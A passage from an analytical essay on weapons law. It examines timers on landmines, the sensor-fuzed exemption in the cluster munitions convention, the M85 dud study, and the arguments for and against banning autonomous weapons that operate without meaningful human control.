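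The percentages cover only activated mines, so a mine that never armed itself does not count as a failure, although it may still be dangerous to handle. They are standards of design and construction, and the protocol does not provide for an inspector to check whether mines met them after a battle. A state could postpone compliance for its older mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force in December 1998.

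The limits give civilians no protection in the first month, because all 10,000 mines may be live until day 30. This period is far longer than the hour allowed for drifting mines in 1907, partly because a landmine stays where it lands while a drifting mine can reach any ship in the area. A landmine that stopped working within an hour would also be of little use for holding ground.

### Fences and sentries as an alternative

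An army may still lay antipersonnel mines that have no timers, as long as it does so by hand and keeps civilians away from them. It must mark the edge of the minefield, put up a fence or other barrier, and have soldiers monitor the area. It must clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces take over these duties. If it loses the ground to an enemy attack, it is excused for as long as it cannot comply, and the enemy must maintain the protections as far as it can.

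The fencing rule has an exception for weapons like the Claymore, which throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may leave one on a tripwire without a fence for up to 72 hours if it is right beside their unit and they watch the area to keep civilians out.

The protocol therefore treats a timer and a guarded fence as alternatives. A sentry at a minefield provides some control over aim by keeping out people whom the mines must not hit. But unlike a soldier who fires a Claymore by hand, the sentry does not decide when a mine goes off. If an enemy patrol cuts the fence at night and one of its men tries to surrender, the mine under his foot will still explode.

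### The two dangers of cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. *Breaking New Ground* (Docherty, 2009) describes two dangers of these weapons. Docherty is a Human Rights Watch researcher who lobbied for the ban, but few on either side of the debate dispute that both dangers exist.

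The first danger is the area that the bomblets cover. Human Rights Watch gives the example of six American M26 rockets, which release 3,864 bomblets over a one-kilometre radius. That is about 314 hectares, with roughly twelve bomblets per hectare. An army can use such a volley against tanks spread out in open country, but in a town it will hit whatever stands between the targets.

The second danger is duds, the bomblets that do not explode when they land. A dud is in effect an unintended landmine, and it may explode years later when a child picks it up.

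In 1974 seven states proposed banning cluster munitions, without success. Talks in the CCW resumed in 2001 but produced only a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons in general. In the summer of 2006 Israel fired about four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last three days of the war, when it knew a ceasefire was coming. The UN estimated that a million had failed to explode, though deminers later halved that estimate. That November the CCW's members again failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway started a separate process that did not need everyone's consent.

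That process led to a conference in Dublin in May 2008. Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, told the delegates that civilians had "paid dearly for the unreliability and inaccuracy" of cluster munitions (Borrie 2008, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*). The delegates adopted a convention that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapons.

### The five conditions for an exemption

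The text published by the Parliament of Australia defines a cluster munition as one designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The definition excludes weapons that dispense smoke or flares, weapons used only for air defence, and weapons that produce electrical or electronic effects. Article 2(2)(c), the important exclusion for human control, exempts a munition that meets five conditions "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions", as quoted in *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), a schedule to a British act of Parliament.

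The table compares the conditions with an Israeli artillery shell that carries M85 bomblets, which many governments in 2008 considered the most reliable of their kind.

| Condition | Shell with M85 bomblets |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 49 or 63, depending on the shell |
| Each weighs more than four kilograms | About 300 grams |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | No target sensor |
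| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Mechanical and pyrotechnic, on newer models |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | None |

The first and third conditions mainly reduce the area effect, and the last two reduce the risk from duds. The weight condition helps with both, since a heavy submunition has room for sensors and electronics, and a child is less likely to pick it up.

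A weapon has to meet all five conditions. *Cluster munitions*, a teaching unit from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, points out that the American CBU-97, a bomb that also finds its own targets, does not qualify. It carries ten canisters that each release four warheads with sensors, which is too many whether one counts the canisters or the warheads.

### How a sensor-fuzed submunition finds a vehicle

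Most of the exempt weapons are artillery shells with two large submunitions, such as the German SMArt 155 and the French and Swedish BONUS. As Jenzen-Jones (2021) explains in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, the gunner fires the shell towards an area that probably contains enemy vehicles. The shell opens at a set point in its flight, and each submunition falls on a parachute or small wings, spinning at an angle so that its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral.

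Infrared sensors pick out objects warmer or cooler than the background. Some models also use radar, or a laser that measures shape. A processor compares the readings with stored target profiles. In the BONUS, an object must match a profile in both infrared signal and three-dimensional shape, and the submunition will not fire at anything too tall, too low or too wide. When a submunition detects a match, it sets off a charge behind a metal dish. The explosion folds the dish into a slug that travels at more than two kilometres a second and hits the vehicle from above, where the armour is thinnest. Most models destroy themselves if they find no match.

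Older sensors still in service have little ability to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, according to Jenzen-Jones. Recent models do better, but some weapons have broader target profiles than others, and some armies may want a profile that also covers unarmoured vehicles. The BONUS's processor can reject a bus because of its shape, but it cannot tell whether a tank's crew has surrendered.

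The negotiators' reasons follow from the two dangers. The EU consortium writes that the definition was meant to cover every cluster munition that caused a humanitarian problem and to leave out sensor-fuzed weapons, which had few submunitions, were more reliable and used sensors to target vehicles. Such a weapon fires at a tank instead of covering a field with explosives in the hope of hitting one. It probably also helped that Germany, France and Sweden, which took part in the talks, had companies that made these shells. But the negotiators did not exempt everything their own armies owned. France withdrew its Ogre shell from service in connection with signing, although the shell's 63 bomblets had self-destruct devices. Each shell scattered them over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, according to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009).

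### Test results and what deminers found in Lebanon

Before Dublin, Britain and some other governments proposed a much wider exemption, which would have allowed any bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below a limit such as 1 per cent. The M85 was their model, because manufacturers and governments that stocked it said that fewer than 1 per cent failed.

In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked this claim in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85 bomblets in 2006. King was a former army bomb-disposal officer, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research institute and Østern for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines. At the three sites with enough data for firm conclusions, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent of the bomblets had failed. These figures exclude cases in which a whole container had not opened properly, so the true rates may have been higher.

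The tests had misled people partly because they took place on hard ground. An M85's self-destruct device matters only if its impact fuse fails, and on hard ground that fuse nearly always works. Norwegian People's Aid calculated that only 35 of the more than 9,300 self-destruct devices in the Norwegian tests had to work, and one in four of those failed. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to think the device was reliable.

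Soft ground cannot fully explain the failures, because King and colleagues thought conditions in Lebanon were generally good for the bomblets to work. Many of the duds they examined had been damaged before landing. Some had been crushed as they left the shell, some had spun too fast, and others had collided or been hit by fragments from a nearby explosion. This damage could stop the arming process before either the impact fuse or the self-destruct device could work.

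The same problem could affect the mine protocol's figure of one in a thousand. If one mine in ten fails to self-destruct and one back-up in a hundred fails, the combined failure rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, but only if the two failures are independent. A hard landing that breaks both devices would raise the real rate. A battery is a better back-up than a second fuse in this respect because it runs down even in a damaged mine. That may be why the 2008 convention requires a self-deactivating feature as well as a self-destruct mechanism.

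Official failure rates for other bomblets also varied widely. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munition questions and answers M26 rocket* (2006) lists Pentagon reports of 5 and 16 per cent for the M77, the bomblet in the M26 rocket, and up to 23 per cent from Congress's audit office. British tests gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the ground and the range. For the volley of six rockets, a 5 per cent failure rate would leave about 190 duds, and 23 per cent nearly 900. A treaty with a 10 per cent limit would have allowed or banned the same rocket depending on which figure it relied on.

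Even a true failure rate of 1 per cent leaves many duds when an army fires enough bomblets. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025) estimates that such a rate would have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon. The negotiators had the M85 study, according to Norwegian People's Aid, and they did not exempt bomblets for having self-destruct devices or for failing less often than a set maximum rate. The study deliberately excluded heavier submunitions that find their own targets, so it gives no failure rate for them. The negotiators judged the reliability of those submunitions largely from tests and manufacturers' claims, the kind of evidence that had turned out to be wrong about the M85.

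### Lithuania's withdrawal

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the convention, citing Russia's heavy use of cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lex International's *Lithuania's withdrawal from the CCM* (2024) sets out the rules on leaving, which are much the same as the Mine Ban Treaty's. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025). The ICRC called it unprecedented because no state had left a global humanitarian treaty before.

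Lithuania's notice also referred to "significant advancements" in technology since 2008 and to self-destruct mechanisms that "minimize humanitarian concerns". Lithuania made no such claim about mines when it left the Mine Ban Treaty soon afterwards. Its argument about cluster munitions is closer to the case for dropping the balloon ban in 1907.

Norwegian People's Aid replied that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the conclusions of the M85 study. The group campaigns for the ban, but its case rests on counts of bomblets on the ground, and Lithuania would need its own field results to answer it. The convention also already permits weapons with a few heavy submunitions that target single vehicles, so Lithuania could have bought those without leaving. Presumably it wanted something cheaper and more useful against infantry.

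The convention still has 124 members, including a dozen that have signed but not ratified it. Civilian deaths and injuries from cluster munitions are rising, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026).

### Have states accepted sensors and timers as control?

A gunner who fires a BONUS shell chooses the area and the moment of firing, but the submunition selects the vehicle, so the weapon fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system. A supporter of such weapons can therefore argue that the law already accepts them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin, exempts a munition with a few heavy submunitions only if they have sensors to detect and engage a single target. Even Norwegian People's Aid lists sensor-fuzed weapons among the acceptable alternatives to cluster munitions. Amended Protocol II also lets an army leave anti-personnel mines unguarded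 if they are built to self-destruct and self-deactivate within set times.

Opponents can reply that the exemption settles only what counts as a cluster munition. Its stated purpose is to avoid wide-area effects and duds, and nothing in it suggests that the negotiators considered whether a person should decide on each attack. If they had thought a good sensor was enough, they would have had no reason to ban the CBU-97, which also has sensors. The convention also does not require sensors in munitions whose submunitions weigh 20 kilograms or more, because its definition excludes those munitions. An exempt weapon must still comply with the general rules on indiscriminate attacks.

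The exemption also seems to cover only material targets. It refers to a "target object", and treaties on the law of war usually use "object" for things, not people. Amended Protocol II, for instance, defines "civilian objects" but refers to civilians separately. On that reading, a submunition that sought out individual soldiers would not qualify. The limit does not protect people inside a vehicle, and Jenzen-Jones notes that some warheads produce several slugs to also hit people and unarmoured vehicles.

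The Mine Ban Treaty is the opponents' best evidence, because the states that negotiated it refused to exempt "smart" mines, as supporters called antipersonnel mines with self-destruct devices. In September 1997 the United States asked to keep the smart mines it packed with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. The National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II* reprints both treaties. The 1996 protocol allows antipersonnel mines that meet its percentages, while the 1997 treaty allows none. But a mine that stops working after four months hardly causes the lasting harm that the 1997 preamble describes.

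The refusal shows that the governments did not consider a timer sufficient for a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a child. It does not prove that they wanted a human decision before each explosion. They may have doubted that the timers would work, a doubt the M85 study later supported, or wanted a ban without exceptions because it would be easier to enforce. Eleven years later, in Dublin, many of the same governments accepted a weapon with both a timer and a sensor that picks out vehicles. The sensor made up for the missing control over aim, but the governments accepted the weapon even though neither device replaces human judgement about whether to attack a particular vehicle at that moment.

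As supporters argue, existing law sometimes permits attacks in which no person has chosen the individual target. The precedent is small, though, as opponents point out, because it involves a shell with two submunitions that operate over a limited area for less than a minute. But the limits on area and time come from how the shells of 2008 worked, and the convention does not require them. A rocket that released nine five-kilogram drones, each able to circle for six hours until it detected a vehicle, could meet all five conditions if the drones had the right electronics. Probably no one in Dublin meant to approve such a weapon.

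## Extending the argument to autonomous weapons

A shell whose submunitions look for tanks for less than a minute attracts little protest. Weapons that search for hours attract far more, and campaigners who want to ban them compare them with mines, gas and germs. The comparison amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. States banned certain weapons partly because users could not control whom the weapons hit, when they went off or how far their effects spread.
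2. Autonomous weapons take the same control away from their users.
3. States should treat like cases alike.
4. States should therefore ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

In their 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic supplied premises 1 and 2 but left premise 3 unstated, as people usually do when they cite a precedent. They compared autonomous weapons with mines because neither has an operator who chooses the moment of attack, and with biological and chemical weapons because the effects of an autonomous weapon are also "potentially uncontrolled".

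A later section examines premise 1. Premise 2 is true by definition for the weapons that Human Rights Watch described in 2016, so it is a substantive claim only under the ICRC's broader definition.

The two organisations narrowed their conclusion four years later. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), again written with the Harvard clinic, proposes two bans. The first would cover weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control, such as systems whose machine learning makes their effects unpredictable or inexplicable. The second would cover weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to target people. The organisations justify the first ban by arguing that a lack of human control also motivated the mine, biological and chemical weapons treaties. For the second, they rely mainly on human rights law. Armies could keep other weapons that select targets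 by sensor if people retained meaningful control over their use. This proposal is easier to defend, but its supporters have to explain what control over such weapons would consist of.

### Control in other branches of law

The 2016 memorandum also drew on law outside disarmament. A state is responsible for the crimes of a private armed group only if it had "effective control" over the operations in which they were committed. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but had not controlled them closely enough to be responsible for their crimes. In 2007, in a case about genocide in Bosnia, the Court added that to be responsible, a state must have controlled the specific operation in which the crimes happened, not just the group's actions overall.

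Command responsibility works in a similar way. A commander is liable for crimes by subordinates only if he knew or had reason to know of them, and was practically able to prevent or punish them but failed to. Environmental law, by contrast, imposes a duty of control. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to "prevent, reduce and control" marine pollution.

These parallels show that courts can work with the idea of control, and the 2007 ruling resembles Human Rights Watch's demand for control over individual attacks. They are much weaker evidence that anyone must keep a person in charge of a weapon. A state that reduces its control over a rebel group becomes less responsible for that group's crimes. Environmental law does impose a duty, but a factory can meet it with an automatic valve, without an official approving each release of waste.

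In a 2015 comment, the body that oversees the African human rights charter declared that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control". But the comment interprets the charter and does not bind states as a treaty does.

### How armies use autonomous targeting now

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, responded to an earlier Human Rights Watch report. He objected that a ban would be premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board". Campaigners replied that states had banned blinding lasers in 1995 before anyone used them in war. That is a fair precedent for acting early, though the objection to blinding lasers was their cruelty, not a lack of human control.

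Schmitt's objection is now out of date. Wood explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that, under the usual definition, armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades, including ships' guns that shoot down missiles and missiles that home in on radar. Most such systems in use or development are meant to destroy equipment, such as tanks, aircraft, ships and incoming missiles, rather than to hunt people.

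Both sides in the war in Ukraine use increasingly autonomous weapons. The operator often still picks the target on a video screen, and the drone's computer follows it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming tends to cut the radio link. A drone used this way falls outside the ICRC's definition because a person chose the target. In June 2025, however, Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. Such reports show that the technology has reached the battlefield, but not how often the drones choose their own targets or choose wrongly, and neither army publishes a count of its drones' mistakes.

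### A loitering munition over 50 square kilometres

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one to search 50 square kilometres for two hours and destroy an armoured vehicle. At launch the commander knows the area, the time limit and the target profile, but not which vehicle the munition will hit.

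The table compares it with an unguided artillery shell fired at a tank that an observer can see, and with an anti-vehicle mine in a road.

| Kind of control | Artillery shell | Loitering munition | Anti-vehicle mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Gunner chooses the point, and the shell lands near it | User chooses the area and type of target; sensors choose the vehicle | User chooses the spot; any heavy enough vehicle sets it off |
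| Timing | Within about a minute of firing | Any moment in two hours | Any moment, perhaps for decades |
| Containment | One explosion | One explosion | One explosion |
| Recall | None | Possible with a working radio link | None, unless someone digs it up or it has a timer |
| Decision | Observer can judge this tank, now | User judges a type of target in an area | User judges whether to mine the road |

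The munition compares worst with the shell on timing and the decision. A circle of 50 square kilometres is about eight kilometres across, so a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cross it in under ten minutes. In two hours the traffic could change completely a dozen times. What the commander knew at launch about vehicles in the area may therefore be useless by the time the munition strikes.

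Control over aim is harder to assess. A munition that steers itself into a vehicle will probably hit that vehicle more reliably than a shell would, but it may have selected the wrong one. Suppose its sensor recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. The area contains 200 civilian vehicles, and the munition inspects every vehicle once, in random order, until it finds a match. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on what else is in the area:

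| Armoured vehicles present | Chance that the munition hits a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 16 per cent |
| 1 | About 58 per cent |
| None | About 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) |

The sensor is equally good in all three cases. If ten tanks are in the area at launch and drive away half an hour later, a fairly safe attack becomes a very dangerous one without any fault in the weapon. Real errors would also be less random, because a sensor that mistakes one model of excavator for a tank will probably do so every time. A single building site could therefore matter more than all the traffic. Wood accepts that anti-tank weapons may hit heavy construction vehicles, and argues that this makes some uses unlawful but not the weapon itself.

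The munition carries one ordinary warhead, so its effects are no harder to contain than those of the older weapons. Containment can fail if an autonomous weapon's payload spreads. Schmitt gives the example of a system that seeks out computer networks used by both soldiers and civilians and attacks them with malware likely to spread into civilian systems. But the malware would spread in the same way if a person had chosen the target, so the failure comes from the payload rather than the autonomy.

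Being able to recall an autonomous munition could be an advantage over the shell. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the CCW talks, describes a case where this matters. If the two sides agree on a ceasefire after someone authorises an attack, even a strike on the authorised target becomes "unintended". According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time and a working means of intervening. Even then, people may trust the machine too readily. Jamming can remove the means of intervening, and armies want onboard targeting largely because of it. A commander should therefore not count on recall in the conditions where an autonomous munition is most useful.

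Premise 2 is therefore partly true of this munition. Like a mine, it takes away control over timing and the individual decision, but only for two hours. Its users can still contain its effects, so the biological and chemical precedents hardly apply.

Premise 3 is harder for the campaigners to defend. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) considers weapons that select targets the commander did not know about when activating them, and compares them with anti-tank mines laid at a mountain pass. Armies may lawfully use those mines without intending to hit any specific tank, and the paper concludes that they may use autonomous weapons on the same basis. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes this kind of use again. Human Rights Watch also relies on a comparison with mines, but it chose anti-personnel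 mines, which most states have banned, unlike anti-tank mines. The American comparison is closer for weapons that target vehicles.

### From control over effects to control over the decision

Opponents can also object that the argument changes its subject. Premise 1 is about people's inability to determine what a weapon does, but by the conclusion campaigners are objecting that no person decides on each attack. A weapon can do exactly what its user expects even when no person decides on each attack.

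"Uncontrolled" means something different for autonomous weapons than it does for germs. An epidemic is uncontrolled because nobody knows where it will end. Human Rights Watch calls the effects of autonomous weapons potentially uncontrolled because the machines and not their operators "would make life-and-death determinations". But if a munition destroys one tank and nothing else, its effects are as well contained as those of any weapon, whether a person or a machine selected the tank.

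The campaigners' answer is stronger for mines, because a tripwire removes both human control over timing and the chance to judge the target. In an uncertain setting, a late human decision is also one of the main ways to control a weapon's effects, because someone who looks at a vehicle just before the strike can notice that it is an excavator.

This answer works less well as sensors improve. If a mine recognised enemy soldiers without error, never harmed anyone who had surrendered, and disarmed itself after an hour, its user could predict its effects very well. The objection about effects would mostly disappear, but no person would have decided on any of the killings. Anyone who still wanted to ban the mine would need a reason to value a human decision for its own sake, and the bans on mines and biological weapons do not clearly provide one.

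### Precision as a form of control

Supporters of autonomous weapons also appeal to control, arguing that a weapon gives its user more control if it hits what the user wants to hit and nothing else. On this view, a reliable tank-hunting munition gives its user more control than a barrage of shells, even though the gunners choose where every shell should land.

In the 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction, the United States argues that existing treaties are not meant to increase human control as such. It insists that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself", but a means of protecting civilians and obeying the law. The paper also distinguishes control from judgement. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a computer recommends a strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. This is a serious problem for any rule that only requires a person to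 approve each attack.

Strong evidence shows that better guidance reduces the number of bombs needed. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) recounts how American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years, flying hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Accurate weapons can also carry smaller warheads. But because people had chosen the bridge, the example shows the value of accurate steering but not of letting a weapon select its target. Many of the paper's other examples have the same limitation.

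The paper includes a weapon that selects targets, the American CBU-105, which scatters warheads that seek armoured vehicles. American officials point out that the Convention on Cluster Munitions recognises the benefits of submunitions that detect a single target. They do not mention that the CBU-105 has too many submunitions to qualify for the convention's exemption for such weapons.

People also select targets badly. Schmitt recalls that in 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was diving to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, failed to recognize them, and destroyed them. A machine would not have felt the crew's fear and might have avoided both mistakes.

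Machines also make mistakes, however, and people go along with them. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as an enemy missile. The 2018 paper on human-machine interaction mentions accidental Patriot shootdowns and concludes that operators need better training. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because shooting down missiles is a much simpler task than picking out military vehicles on a busy road.

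Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, add that speed can improve precision, because civilians have less time to enter the area if a weapon strikes sooner after identifying a target. They point to NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya, when crewed aircraft reportedly reacted too slowly to hit fast-moving vehicles accurately in towns. This supports using a munition that is already overhead when a tank appears, but not allowing a long gap between a commander's last look at the area and the strike.

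Wood describes a hard case in which an enemy headquarters contains soldiers and five to ten civilians, with an occupied office building next door. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the headquarters. A small armed drone could instead go in and shoot people in uniform or holding weapons, but would probably also kill three to five civilians because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephones for pistols. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would oblige the commander to use it.

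If the bomb and the drone really were the only choices, it would be difficult to tell the civilians who would survive the drone that the bomb was better. But the example is persuasive largely because it leaves out other options the commander might have, such as waiting until the cleaners and secretaries have gone home or putting a person behind the drone's camera. Wood also treats the building as the target and the dead cleaner as an incidental loss. That description fits a bomb, which does not select anyone. The drone shoots the cleaner because its software has classified him as a soldier, which looks much more like a mistaken attack on a civilian than like collateral damage.

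Precision is a form of control over a weapon's effects, and campaigners for a ban cannot dismiss it. An argument based only on protecting civilians from uncontrolled weapons would support using autonomous weapons if they hit fewer civilians than the available alternatives.

### Projectiles in flight and smarter triggers

Armies have long used arrows and shells, which nobody can recall once fired. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses an archer to explain why this precedent does not settle whether humans control autonomous weapons. An expert archer controls a shot by reading the wind and waiting for a lull, but that control depends on how long the arrow takes to arrive and what might go wrong in the meantime. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), the same researcher, now publishing as Conroy, notes that most modern weapons leave a gap in time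 and space between decision and impact. Conroy argues that people who add autonomous functions within that gap must understand and vouch for what the weapon will do there.

For the loitering munition, the gap is up to two hours instead of about a minute. Length alone cannot be decisive, because a cruise missile may also fly for more than an hour. But the missile's user has chosen a particular building, which will not move. The loitering munition differs from ordinary projectiles because it combines a long delay with a target that nobody has yet identified.

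Another objection is that autonomous weapons differ from mines. Anderson and Waxman argue that an antipersonnel mine is merely "triggered", whereas an autonomous weapon makes a "selection among" possible targets. They set mines aside as autonomous only in the sense of being too crude to aim. If they are right, the mine ban provides little guidance about a weapon with cameras and a computer.

Mines and autonomous munitions do differ, but probably only in degree. A pressure plate responds only to weight, while a munition may compare shape, heat and movement with a stored profile. Both apply a rule that somebody set beforehand. A better rule gives the user more control over what the weapon hits, but the user still doesn't decide whether to attack a particular vehicle. The objection is also awkward for the United States, which cites anti-tank mines as a precedent. If sensors make the comparison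 with banned mines worthless, they must also weaken the comparison with lawful ones.

### Who has to make the legal judgement?

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that existing law does not require a human to decide on every target, as long as the attacks are lawful. Schmitt maintains that even a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians could be lawful if its users confined it to a remote desert or an empty stretch of ocean. He compares it with the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, which were lawful against troops in the desert but not against cities. A weapon of this kind would need reliable limits on area or time to keep it away from civilians.

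Anderson and Waxman add that people would still make much of the legal assessment before launch and could set stricter limits than the law requires, for example by programming a weapon not to fire if it detects any civilian. The United States agrees that the law's duties fall on people, not machines, and concludes that a machine need not make legal assessments.

The campaigners draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They argue that if only people can make legal judgements, somebody has to be in a position to make them. Human Rights Watch argues that people must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage case by case, and that this takes human reason. Suchman argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for the CCW talks, that a soldier always has to interpret a rule in the light of the situation, whereas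 an algorithm executes its rule as written. The law requires an attacker to hold fire when a reasonable person would hesitate, and Schmitt himself admits that this standard is difficult to put into software.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as one attack. If a munition's two-hour search is a single attack, the commander can judge it at launch by estimating the expected harm across the area. If the attack begins when the munition selects a vehicle, nobody has judged it. Suppose a school bus parks beside a tank after ninety minutes. The commander may have allowed for a general risk to traffic but knew nothing about that bus. The American position supports the first reading, since it holds that firing a weapon may be only one part of an attack.

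Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch proposal that placed meaningful control at the planning stage, calling such approaches too permissive. They also think that any single formula for every weapon and use will be either too loose or too strict. Both criticisms seem right. Human judgement at the planning stage may be enough for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, but not for a weapon that spends two hours flying over farmland.

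Some military researchers want to move further from control over individual attacks. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual standard assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would treat autonomous systems more as officers treat subordinates under "mission command", where a commander sets the aim and the limits and leaves others to work out the details. But mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and the researchers themselves judge that machines satisfy several of its principles only in some contexts. A lieutenant who sees a school bus near an enemy tank can work out that the colonel would not want the tank destroyed at that moment, whereas a munition's designers would have had to foresee the bus, or something like it.

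Even if current law does not require a human decision, states can make a new rule that does. The objection defeats only the stronger claim that autonomous weapons are already illegal as a class.

### When nobody can predict the software

Machine learning gives premise 2 its best support. Engineers can write a target profile by hand, as a range of sizes and temperatures, and a weapons reviewer can read it. Engineers can also train a neural network by showing it thousands of labelled pictures and adjusting its internal settings until its answers match the labels. No engineer writes down the resulting rule, and people often cannot reconstruct it afterwards. The network may identify tanks by their muddy tracks, for example, because most of the tanks in its pictures had them. Tanks in the field may also look different from those in the pictures. Crews in Ukraine have welded cages and hung netting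 on their vehicles, which changes the shapes a sensor detects.

Testing provides only limited assurance. Suppose a network inspects 1,000 civilian vehicles and mistakes none of them for a tank. Under a standard statistical rule, the upper limit on its error rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is three divided by the number of trials, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a munition that inspected 200 civilian vehicles in an area without tanks would have a 45 per cent chance of attacking one. The limit also assumes that vehicles in the war zone resemble those in the test.

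Wood replies that a weapon need only be predictable enough for a particular mission, so a less predictable weapon would have fewer permissible uses. This argument holds when commanders know how unpredictable their weapon is. They may not know this when a weapon that relies on a trained network is used in an unfamiliar place, because its error rate was estimated under different conditions. Without a reliable estimate, they cannot judge whether the weapon is predictable enough for the mission. This problem resembles the older objection to weapons whose effects nobody could foresee, and it supports the ban that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2020 on systems with unpredictable or inexplicable effects.

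The argument does not support a ban on everything that uses machine learning. Conroy warns that learning systems can be "very unreliable" and that buyers should distrust the arms industry's advertising, but she also thinks autonomous weapons can be highly reliable at a narrow range of tasks, such as defending a ship against missiles. She adds that making weapons predictable may do little to prevent the worst harm, because in some of the most shocking recent cases involving AI, people planned the attacks meticulously and the software did what they asked.

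### Searching for people instead of vehicles

If the munition's target profile described soldiers instead of armoured vehicles, the comparison with banned mines would be much closer. Errors would also be more dangerous, because there are usually more civilians than civilian vehicles. If the munition scanned 5,000 civilians and misclassified one in a thousand as a soldier, it would produce five false targets.

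Wood thinks software can already recognise uniforms and the usual gestures of surrender, such as raised hands. He notes that the law protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so a weapon only has to recognise the expression. The law also protects soldiers too badly wounded to defend themselves, who are harder to recognise. Wood replies that pilots cannot recognise them from the air either, and that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. But an infantryman in a trench can see that a man is unconscious. If an army replaced the infantryman with a drone that could not, the drone would kill wounded soldiers whom the law would have required the infantryman to spare.

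Civil wars are harder still, because fighters may have no uniforms and civilians may carry rifles to protect their homes. Wood suggests that an autonomous weapon could treat each person as a civilian until that person aimed a weapon at the people the system was protecting. It would not attack lookouts or people who direct mortar fire by telephone, though the law may allow soldiers to attack them. An army might accept that restriction when guarding a base, but would probably find it too limiting in an offensive. Armies therefore have the least reason to buy this cautious version, even though it is the easiest to justify.

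### Dignity and accountability

Two other objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on premise 1. One is that letting a machine determine who dies violates human dignity, an objection that could apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or the meaning of its loss, and that empathy sometimes stops a person from firing. The Holy See told the CCW meetings that prudential judgement "cannot be put into algorithms".

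Anderson and Waxman accept that it is troubling for a machine to decide that someone will die, but they do not think dignity should outweigh saving lives. If a machine clearly killed fewer people and did less damage, they would use it. Schmitt adds that emotions also drive soldiers to massacre people, as in Rwanda and the Balkans. These replies are strong if the machines do save lives, but something may still be lost. Someone may reasonably prefer a somewhat higher risk of death to a world in which software chooses whom to kill, and evidence about accuracy cannot show whether that preference is right.

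In 2020, Human Rights Watch proposed a dignity-based ban on weapons that select people. Our loitering munition selects vehicles, so the ban would not cover it, even though its strike would probably kill the crew.

Autonomous weapons also raise a problem of accountability. Nobody can punish a machine, and Human Rights Watch fears that a commander would escape criminal liability for a strike he did not intend and could not have prevented. The United States denies that there is an accountability gap, arguing that people remain responsible for their decisions to use a weapon. It also expects autonomous weapons to make investigations easier by recording what they do.

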